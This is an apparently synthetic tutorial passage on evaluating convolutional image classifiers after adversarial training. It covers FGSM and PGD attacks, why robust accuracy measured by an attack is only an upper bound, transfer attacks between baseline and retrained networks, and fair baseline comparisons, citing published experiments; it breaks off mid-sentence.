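# Measuring how vulnerable a convolutional network remains after adversarial retraining

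## What is adversarial retraining, and what does an attack measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is typically a picture that looks unchanged to a person but is mislabelled by an image classifier that recognised the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported such examples in deep networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Adversarial retraining, usually called adversarial training in the literature, is the best-known countermeasure. Developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels to make it resist them. The retrained network usually withstands some attacks that defeat the original but still fails under others. Researchers measure the remaining vulnerability by attacking the network again and counting its errors.

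### The network and its gradients

A convolutional network is a function that turns pixel values into scores. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used one small enough to follow layer by layer. Its input is a 28×28 greyscale picture of a piece of clothing, stored as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The first layer slides 32 filters of 3×3 pixels across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A step called ReLU then sets negative responses to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 block. A second round of these steps, with 64 filters, produces 64 maps of 7×7, or 3,136 numbers. A final linear layer combines these into ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class of clothing.

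Write $Z(x)$ for the logits of picture $x$ and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, $C(x) = \arg\max_c Z(x)_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class $y$ receives:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{Z(x)_y}}{\sum_c e^{Z(x)_c}}.$$

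If the true class gets a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train the network can also attack it.

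### The permitted change

For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Most work uses one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

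Image files commonly store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software then divides by 255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every channel of every pixel by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A channel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write this budget as 8.

The two norms permit different attacks. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32×32 pixels and three channels, which gives 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget could instead use all of it on one channel of one pixel and shift it by 127 levels. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other. For *RobustBench*,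 a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They took these values from earlier literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted region.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes can cause errors because networks behave almost linearly and their inputs have very many dimensions. Take a single linear unit with weights $w$. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output grows by $\varepsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $d$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, that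 is about 96 times $m$, although no single value has moved by more than eight levels, or about 3% of its range. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared noise with adversarial changes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. With adversarial changes that had a standard deviation of about 0.06, it classified none correctly.

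The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The norm and the budget set the capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may at most submit inputs and read the predictions. A black-box attacker can still mount a transfer attack by building a substitute network, attacking it, and using the resulting inputs against the original.

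Evaluations of retrained networks normally assume white-box access. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a network that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Restricting attacks to small-norm changes is more open to criticism, since real attackers may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues called such threat models "highly limited" but defended them, arguing that a network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

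### From one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss at $x$. For a purely linear two-class model, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. In a deep network the loss surface is curved, so a direction that raises the loss at $x$ may no longer do so once the pixels have moved by $\varepsilon$.

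Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs: climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

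With Durgule's settings, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.025, a pixel whose original value is 0.40 can end anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50. The run starts at a random point in the permitted region, so the pixel might start at 0.43. If the gradient there is positive, the pixel moves to 0.455, then to 0.48, and then to 0.505, which is outside the region, so the projection puts it back at 0.50. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel's value decreases. A pixel whose original value is 0.95 also cannot exceed 1, the maximum pixel value. The attack updates all 784 pixels at once, for 20 steps. Crossing the region takes eight steps, so 20 steps leave room for changes of direction.

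The result of an attack depends on where it starts. Durgule therefore ran the attack from three random starting points and counted a picture as robust only if all three runs failed.

Further restarts may add little. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that made PGD the standard attack, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where gradient methods do not find them.

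### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each picture that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss for a picture were close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed on it.

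Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a network of useful size, so PGD stands in for it. One training update then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbed pictures and draw the next batch.

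Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies the third step by showing that the ordinary weight gradient, computed at the worst-case perturbation, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because ReLU and pooling put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps of two levels each within a budget of eight, so each update needed seven extra gradient computations and was roughly eight times as much work as an ordinary one. They trained only on perturbed pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier given equal weight to the loss on clean and on perturbed pictures, and Durgule did the same.

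Using the current weights in step 2 matters a good deal. Attacking the original network once, adding the resulting pictures to the training data and retraining would take less computation, but it would replace the formula's maximum over the whole permitted region with a maximum over a short list of points. The network can learn to classify every point on the list while its loss stays high elsewhere in the region. The listed points also exploited the old weights, which retraining has changed. Early work avoided a wholly fixed list. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it, and Goodfellow and colleagues regenerated theirs as the model changed.

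Fixed lists of candidate images are still useful as test problems for optimisation methods. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) trains a small convolutional network on 20 MNIST digits, with ten fixed candidates for each, and states that the experiment does not test robustness to unrestricted changes.

Fresh examples are not enough either if the attack that makes them is too narrow. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large perturbation budget, the network overfitted to the restricted set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against PGD. Gradient masking can cause this: adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

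### Three measures

Take $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified pictures that the network classifies correctly:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change:

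$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i+\delta) = y_i \text{ for all permitted } \delta\big].$$

The phrase "for all" puts this quantity out of direct reach. What an evaluator can compute is the accuracy that remains after a particular attack $a$, which turns $x_i$ into $a(x_i)$:

$$\hat A_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(a(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

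The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack causes the network to misclassify. It equals $1 - \hat A_a(\varepsilon) / A_{\text{clean}}$.

Durgule's three networks share one architecture and differ only in their training. The accuracies below are Durgule's, measured under 20-step PGD with three restarts, and the success rates are calculated from them using the formula.

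| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Attack success, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Attack success, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 91.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 90.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 10.9% | 68.2% | 19.2% |

The network trained at a budget of 0.1 keeps 73.0% accuracy at that budget and almost none at twice that. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without its norm and $\varepsilon$. Both retrained networks also lost clean accuracy, which is common. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than the early ones did, though a substantial gap remains.

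The attack success rate can mislead on its own. A network that gives every picture the same label has a clean accuracy of only 10% on ten equally common classes, but no attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate is 0%, the best possible score. This happens in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse to one fixed class when they trained them against PGD.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

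When an attack succeeds, it leaves behind a picture that anyone can check. The change is within the budget, the network gives the wrong label, and the weakness is beyond dispute. When an attack fails, the evaluator knows only that one search, along a few paths through a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, did not come upon an error. Every picture on which the attack succeeds is truly vulnerable, but some of the others may be vulnerable too. Hence, for any attack $a$ that stays within the threat model,

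$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \hat A_a(\varepsilon).$$

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so a stronger attack can lower it without any change to the network. Mądry and colleagues showed this on a single MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The drop from the first figure to the last is about 630 of the 10,000 test digits, which someone who saw only the FGSM result would have thought were safe.

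The bound is sometimes far from the true value. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, retrained a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy and cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then designed three new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every picture they tried.

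An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a picture as robust only if it survives all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommended this picture-by-picture count over separate averages for each attack. Even a weaker attacker can help tighten the bound. After Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their MNIST network, a fresh white-box FGSM attack at a budget of 0.25 gave an error rate of 17.9%, while examples made on the old network gave 19.6%. The true error rate at that budget was therefore at least 19.6%. AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that is today's standard minimum test, combines its attacks' successes in the same way.

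Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many are run. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value for norm-bounded changes is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Random testing does not help much, because a system that fails once in a billion trials has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change alters a picture's label. The share of pictures with such a proof is the certified accuracy, which is often far below the true robust accuracy.

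The inequality also affects comparisons between two networks. Durgule's baseline scored 0% under attack, and since accuracy cannot go lower, that value is exact. The retrained network's 73.0% is an upper bound, so retraining gained at most 73 percentage points at that budget, and a better attack could reveal a smaller gain. When the baseline's measured accuracy is above zero, both numbers are upper bounds, and the true gain may be smaller or larger than the measured one, depending on which network the attack suited better.

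## Which adversarial examples should the retrained network face?

An attack's result also depends on which network the attacker used to make the examples. A common error is to retrain a network on examples made once on the baseline and then measure its accuracy on a static test set, which contains either held-out images from the same batch or other images attacked through the baseline. Accuracy on this set usually rises steeply, but an attacker who has the retrained network will compute new gradients and find new perturbations.

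### The error in two dimensions

For example, a classifier might have two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and predict the positive class whenever its score is above zero. The baseline's score is $x_1$. The point (0.2, 0.2) belongs to the positive class, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3. Only $x_1$ affects the score, so the attack lowers it by 0.3, which moves the point to (−0.1, 0.2). The score is now −0.1, so the baseline misclassifies the point.

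The developer adds (−0.1, 0.2) to the training data with its correct label. A model whose score is $x_2$ fits both the original point and the new one, so retraining may well produce it. This model classifies the stored example correctly, with a score of 0.2, so accuracy on the static test set rises from 0% to 100%. But a fresh attack that lowers the second feature moves the original point to (0.2, −0.1), which the retrained model misclassifies. Robust accuracy at the original point is therefore 0% both before and after retraining.

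A longer list of stored examples does not cure the problem. The score $x_1 + x_2$ is positive on both adversarial points found so far, yet it drops to −0.2 at (−0.1, −0.1), which is also within the budget. To be robust here, a model needs a positive score on the whole square in which each feature runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The score $x_1 + x_2 + 0.3$ meets that condition, since its lowest value on the square is 0.1. (Whether it then misclassifies negative points depends on where those lie.)

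### Stored examples on real networks

Convolutional networks show the same pattern. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and takes the smallest step across the nearest class boundary. They added 50,000 DeepFool examples to the CIFAR-10 training data of a VGG16 network and kept another 10,000 for testing. The retrained network classified 90.13% of the test examples correctly, close to its 92.02% on clean pictures. But when they ran DeepFool on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before retraining. Testing on held-out examples had missed this vulnerability, so the attack must also be rerun on the retrained network.

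DeepFool's 99% success rate needs careful reading because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It keeps enlarging the change until the label flips, so it should almost always succeed on any network. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate for such attacks. Retraining may have forced DeepFool to make larger changes, which the success rate does not measure. The experiment does show that 90% accuracy on stored examples cannot be used to predict how well the network will resist a fresh attack. Thakur and colleagues also tried adding one fixed pattern to every picture, limited to ten levels per channel. This attack's success rate fell from 82% to 13% after retraining, but a single pattern for all pictures is a far narrower attack than one computed for each.

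Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, made the comparison with a fixed budget, but on a logistic regression that predicts income from census data, not an image classifier. They trained one model on stored PGD examples from a frozen baseline and another on examples renewed during training. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations of each feature, fresh attacks succeeded 15.44% and 32.20% of the time against the model trained on stored examples, and 0.77% and 1.59% of the time against the other. Attacks on their undefended model succeeded only 14.33% of the time at the larger budget of 0.3, so training on stored examples seems to have made the model more vulnerable. This is possibly because an attack on a linear model shifts each feature in the same direction for every member of a class, so the stored shifts reveal the label and a model can learn to rely on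 them.

A study of road signs shows how reused examples can make a defence look successful. In *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection*, Aung, Fadila and colleagues (2017) trained two convolutional networks on German traffic signs in 43 classes. They wanted to protect the larger one, DeepCNN, and used the smaller one, AdversarialCNN, only to make adversarial examples. They attacked AdversarialCNN with FGSM and with the Jacobian saliency map method, which changes a few influential pixels a lot instead of changing all pixels slightly, and split the resulting examples into training and test sets. Before retraining, DeepCNN correctly classified 98.8% of the clean test signs but only 50.9% of the adversarial ones. After retraining, it correctly classified 91.5% of the adversarial test signs.

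Aung and colleagues tested only transfer attacks. They took both the training and the test examples from AdversarialCNN and never computed a gradient on the retrained DeepCNN. The 50.9% probably overstates the undefended network's robustness, since nobody attacked that network directly either. Aung and colleagues also combined adversarial training with defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken by then, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone. The result supports only the claim that the retrained network withstands two kinds of perturbation made on one smaller network. The study assumed an attacker who knows the training data but not the target's weights, but such an attacker could still build a better substitute than AdversarialCNN.

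### The source-by-target table

An evaluator can avoid the error by attacking both networks and testing each set of examples on both. The results fill a two-by-two table. The one below presents results from two published experiments as error rates. The MNIST figures come from Goodfellow and colleagues, who used FGSM with a budget of 0.25. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who used seven-step PGD with a budget of eight levels on a wide convolutional network.

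| Examples made on | Errors of the baseline | Errors of the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | MNIST 89.4%; CIFAR-10 95.9% | MNIST 19.6%; CIFAR-10 14.0% |
| Retrained network | MNIST 40.9%; CIFAR-10 20.3% | MNIST 17.9%; CIFAR-10 50.0% |

(For the CIFAR-10 transfers, the source was a separately trained network of the same design, with different random starting weights.)

The baseline's error rate on adversarial examples generated against it shows whether the attack works. If it is low, the attack is too weak or has a bug, and there is little point in reading the rest of the table.

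A static test set of adversarial examples made against the baseline network measures only how many of the old weaknesses survive retraining. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's error rate is 14.0% on these examples and 12.7% on clean pictures, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that the attack had become almost harmless.

The retrained network's error rate on adversarial examples generated against it is the estimate of its remaining vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured an error rate of 50.0% with a seven-step attack and 54.2% with a 20-step attack. The static test would have understated the error rate by about 40 percentage points.

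The baseline's errors on the retrained network's adversarial examples show how far the two networks share weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, most of the pictures that fool the retrained network do not fool the baseline, so the two networks fail in different directions. The same happens in the two-feature example, where each model misclassifies its own adversarial point but classifies the other's correctly. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't mean that the baseline is more robust, since its own adversarial examples fool it almost every time.

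The two figures for the retrained network can also be checked against each other. A direct attack uses more information about the network than a transferred one, so it should do at least as much damage. On CIFAR-10 it did much more. On MNIST, however, the old network's examples did slightly more damage than the direct attack, so one-step FGSM was not the worst case for this network. FGSM missed a damaging change on at least 1.7% of the digits, about 170 of 10,000, and on more if it succeeded on any digits where the transferred attack failed.

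Goodfellow and colleagues used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, rather than a convolutional one. Their error rates therefore don't predict what a convolutional network would score, but the conclusion about FGSM does not depend on the architecture. Even though they used the better procedure of renewing their examples throughout training, the resulting network still misclassified some of the old examples.

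A picture-by-picture count also shows which pictures the network classifies correctly under the direct attack but misclassifies under a transferred one. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether those pictures have something in common and why the direct attack failed on them.

### Choosing the source network

Transfer attacks that use examples made against the undefended baseline are often weak against a retrained network. Mądry and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy on examples made against an ordinary network, but only 64.2% on examples made against an independent network trained against PGD in the same way. Attacking the retrained network directly reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, so changing the source closed more than half of the gap between the transfer and direct attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both an undefended baseline and a strong adversarially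 trained network as sources.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, collected ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches). For the transfer test, they used eight of these as sources and 16 as targets, with 2,000 pictures. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy on examples from ordinary sources, but only 13.16% on examples from adversarially trained ones. Ordinary targets also did worse on examples from adversarially trained sources, with 26.58% accuracy compared with 32.88%. They concluded that adversarial training makes a network a better source of attacks in general.

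In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models, taking the defended ones from RobustBench. They agree with only half of this. The table below shows how many percentage points each kind of attack adds to the target's clean error. The figures for Awad and colleagues are calculated from their average accuracies. Those for Fenaux and colleagues are for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks they tried, with a source model of moderate robustness.

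| Source | Target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 45.4 | 33.9 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 16.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 51.7 | 10.6 | 23.8 |
| Defended | Defended | 51.2 | 8.1 | 17.2 |

In both studies, adversarial examples made on a defended network did several times as much damage to a defended target as examples made on an ordinary network. The results differed for ordinary targets, where examples from the defended network did slightly more damage than those from the ordinary one in Awad and colleagues' study and far less in Fenaux and colleagues' study.

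The perturbation budgets probably explain much of the conflict. Awad and colleagues trained their networks with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with 16/255, eight times as much. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarially trained networks make better sources than ordinary networks only if they were trained with small budgets. The RobustBench models are mostly built for budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Because Awad and colleagues used attacks far larger than any their networks had trained on, their 13.16% does not estimate how vulnerable those networks are within their own budget.

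Even the data of Awad and colleagues contain exceptions to the rule, and these matter when comparing a network with its own baseline. When source and target came from the same family, examples from the ordinary source sometimes lowered the ordinary target's accuracy more than examples from the adversarially trained source did. An ordinary DenseNet201 had 8.45% accuracy on examples from an ordinary DenseNet121 and 11.95% on examples from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. The same reversal occurred within the EfficientNet and vision-transformer families.

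At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, using a better source model raises attack success moderately. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Robust source models raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across the attacks and targets they tested. For BASES, an attack that combines several source models and adjusts their weights using the target's outputs, the success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

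An evaluator should therefore use at least two sources of transferred examples, the baseline and an independently trained robust network with a similar budget. The robust network need not be the best available, because Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent relation between a source's robustness and the damage its examples did to other defended models. Attacking the retrained network directly is still necessary in every case.

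### When a transferred example still tells something

A static test can expose weaknesses but cannot rule them out. It takes little compute because the examples already exist. If the network still fails on many of them, retraining has not fixed even its old weaknesses.

Transferred examples are also useful when the direct attack may be unreliable, for instance because of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it scored 95.1% under direct FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy of 90.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.5% on PGD examples transferred from an ordinary network. An evaluator with only those two results would know that the 95.1% overstated the network's robustness. The transferred examples still badly understated its vulnerability, since direct PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

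Finally, in some threat models the attacker has no access to the weights, so a transfer attack is the realistic choice. But the attacker should still be allowed to know that the developer retrained the network. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and a static test set from the old baseline represents such an attacker.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes two attacks for someone who has the training data but not the network's weights. In the simpler attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the original pictures and labels. An attacker who can also query the defended network replaces the original labels with that network's outputs before training the substitute. The substitute then imitates the defended network, including its errors, so its adversarial examples should transfer better.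 Mahmood and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

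## Which baseline models make the comparison fair?

Mahmood and colleagues compared each defence with an undefended network, the usual baseline. At standard budgets, almost any defence wins this comparison. The last of the 99 rows in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 is an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A defence's gain over this network equals the defence's robust accuracy, so the baseline adds no information. One small network, designed for provable robustness, gains 32.64 percentage points even though it misclassifies more than half of the clean pictures.

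Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so an ordinary network that fails at 1/255 and one that fails only at 6/255 get the same score at 8/255. Smaller budgets avoid this floor effect. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST without any defence and ran a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, on 100 test digits for each. At a budget of 0.006, one fiftieth of the usual 0.3, the verifier proved that no permitted change would alter the network's answer for an average of 81.6% of the digits. This fell to 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. To measure how much retraining has gained, an evaluator should therefore also test the retrained and undefended networks at budgets where the undefended one still classifies some images correctly.

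An undefended baseline confirms that the attack works at the standard perturbation budget, and comparing its clean accuracy with the defended network's shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. Other baselines are needed to show which part of a defence produced the robustness and whether a simpler defence would have done as well.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
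| Ordinary training with the same architecture, data, augmentation and epochs | The cost in clean accuracy |
| The same, with random noise added to the training pictures | Whether adversarial changes help more than random ones |
| Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and data | What a new method adds to the standard one |
| The retrained network without one of its components | What that component contributes |

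### The cost in clean accuracy

The apparent loss of clean accuracy in a robust model depends heavily on which ordinary model it is compared with. *VanillaBench* compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary model on record, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, and found an average loss of 12.01 points. The average loss was 7.59 points when the ordinary models had the same or a similar architecture. More than a third of the larger figure therefore came from differences in architecture.

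Even the matched figures are approximate. Across its four sets of models, *VanillaBench* found a match for 184 robust models, but 94 of those matches use a related architecture. For example, it matched WideResNet-70-16 with WideResNet-40-8. (The first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width.) Training details also affect the baseline's accuracy. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy, while *VanillaBench* uses a published figure of 96.0% for the same architecture. A robust model of that design would appear to have lost 1.2 points more when compared with the *VanillaBench* figure.

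Evaluators can make the comparison fair by training the ordinary network themselves. It should see the same pictures as the adversarially retrained network, with the same augmentation (random crops, flips and similar variations), for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

### Random noise

Training a control network on random noise tests whether adversarial retraining helps only because it exposes the network to altered pictures, or whether any alteration of the same size would help. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two such controls on MNIST. For one, they randomly added or subtracted the maximum allowed change at every pixel, and for the other, they changed each pixel by a random amount within that limit. Under FGSM, the controls had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the undefended network's 89.4%, while the adversarially trained network had an error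 rate of 17.9%.

The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, so most noisy pictures are about as easy to classify as clean ones, and some are easier. The network therefore learns little from them.

The experiment's one weakness is that it may not have controlled for network size. Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged the adversarially trained network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and they described the undefended one only as the "same kind of model". Size can hardly explain a drop of 71.5 points, since far larger undefended networks fail completely on CIFAR-10, but a strict control would use one stated size for all four networks.

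### Plain adversarial training

Many defences combine adversarial training with a new component. If the only baseline is an undefended network, robustness that came from adversarial training is wrongly attributed to the new component.

ME-Net, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes a random share of each picture's pixels and reconstructs them before the network classifies the picture. Its developers reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2020) measured 26.3% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. That is 26 points better than an undefended network, but lower than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' model kept under AutoAttack with adversarial training alone.

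Croce and Hein tested the two models differently. They ran all four attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model, a WideResNet-34-10, using all 10,000 test pictures. ME-Net is slow, so they tested it on 1,000 pictures, which leaves a sampling error of one or two points. Its random deletions make its answers vary, so they averaged each gradient over 20 computations and the accuracy over five runs. They also left out two of the four attacks, which could only have lowered ME-Net's score further. However, ME-Net used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, which put it at a disadvantage.

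*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) compares an adversarially trained ME-Net with a baseline of the same architecture. ME-Net kept 50% accuracy under the original style of attack, but only 32% when the attack averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. The same ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst changes, and they report the same outcome for many other defences combined with adversarial training.

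Nineteen defended networks rank below Mądry and colleagues' model on the RobustBench leaderboard, although some are smaller or come from methods meant to make training require less computation.

### Removing one component at a time

Mixup Inference is another defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined. It blends the input with 15 random pictures that the network assigns to other classes, and averages the network's outputs over the blends. The underlying network had already undergone a form of adversarial training, and it kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending. With blending, the defence's developers measured about 57%, apparently a gain of more than 14 points. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, which showed that nearly all of the robustness had come from the adversarial training. They expected more attack steps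 to lower the accuracy further.

A similar reversal has happened at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operation to the features of an already trained network. When its developers applied it to the best model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that took the new operation into account lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

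Each version therefore needs an attack that suits it, as a study from 2025 illustrates. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared two methods that try to move the decision boundary away from the training pictures. The simple one, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the distance to the boundary with a single gradient calculation:

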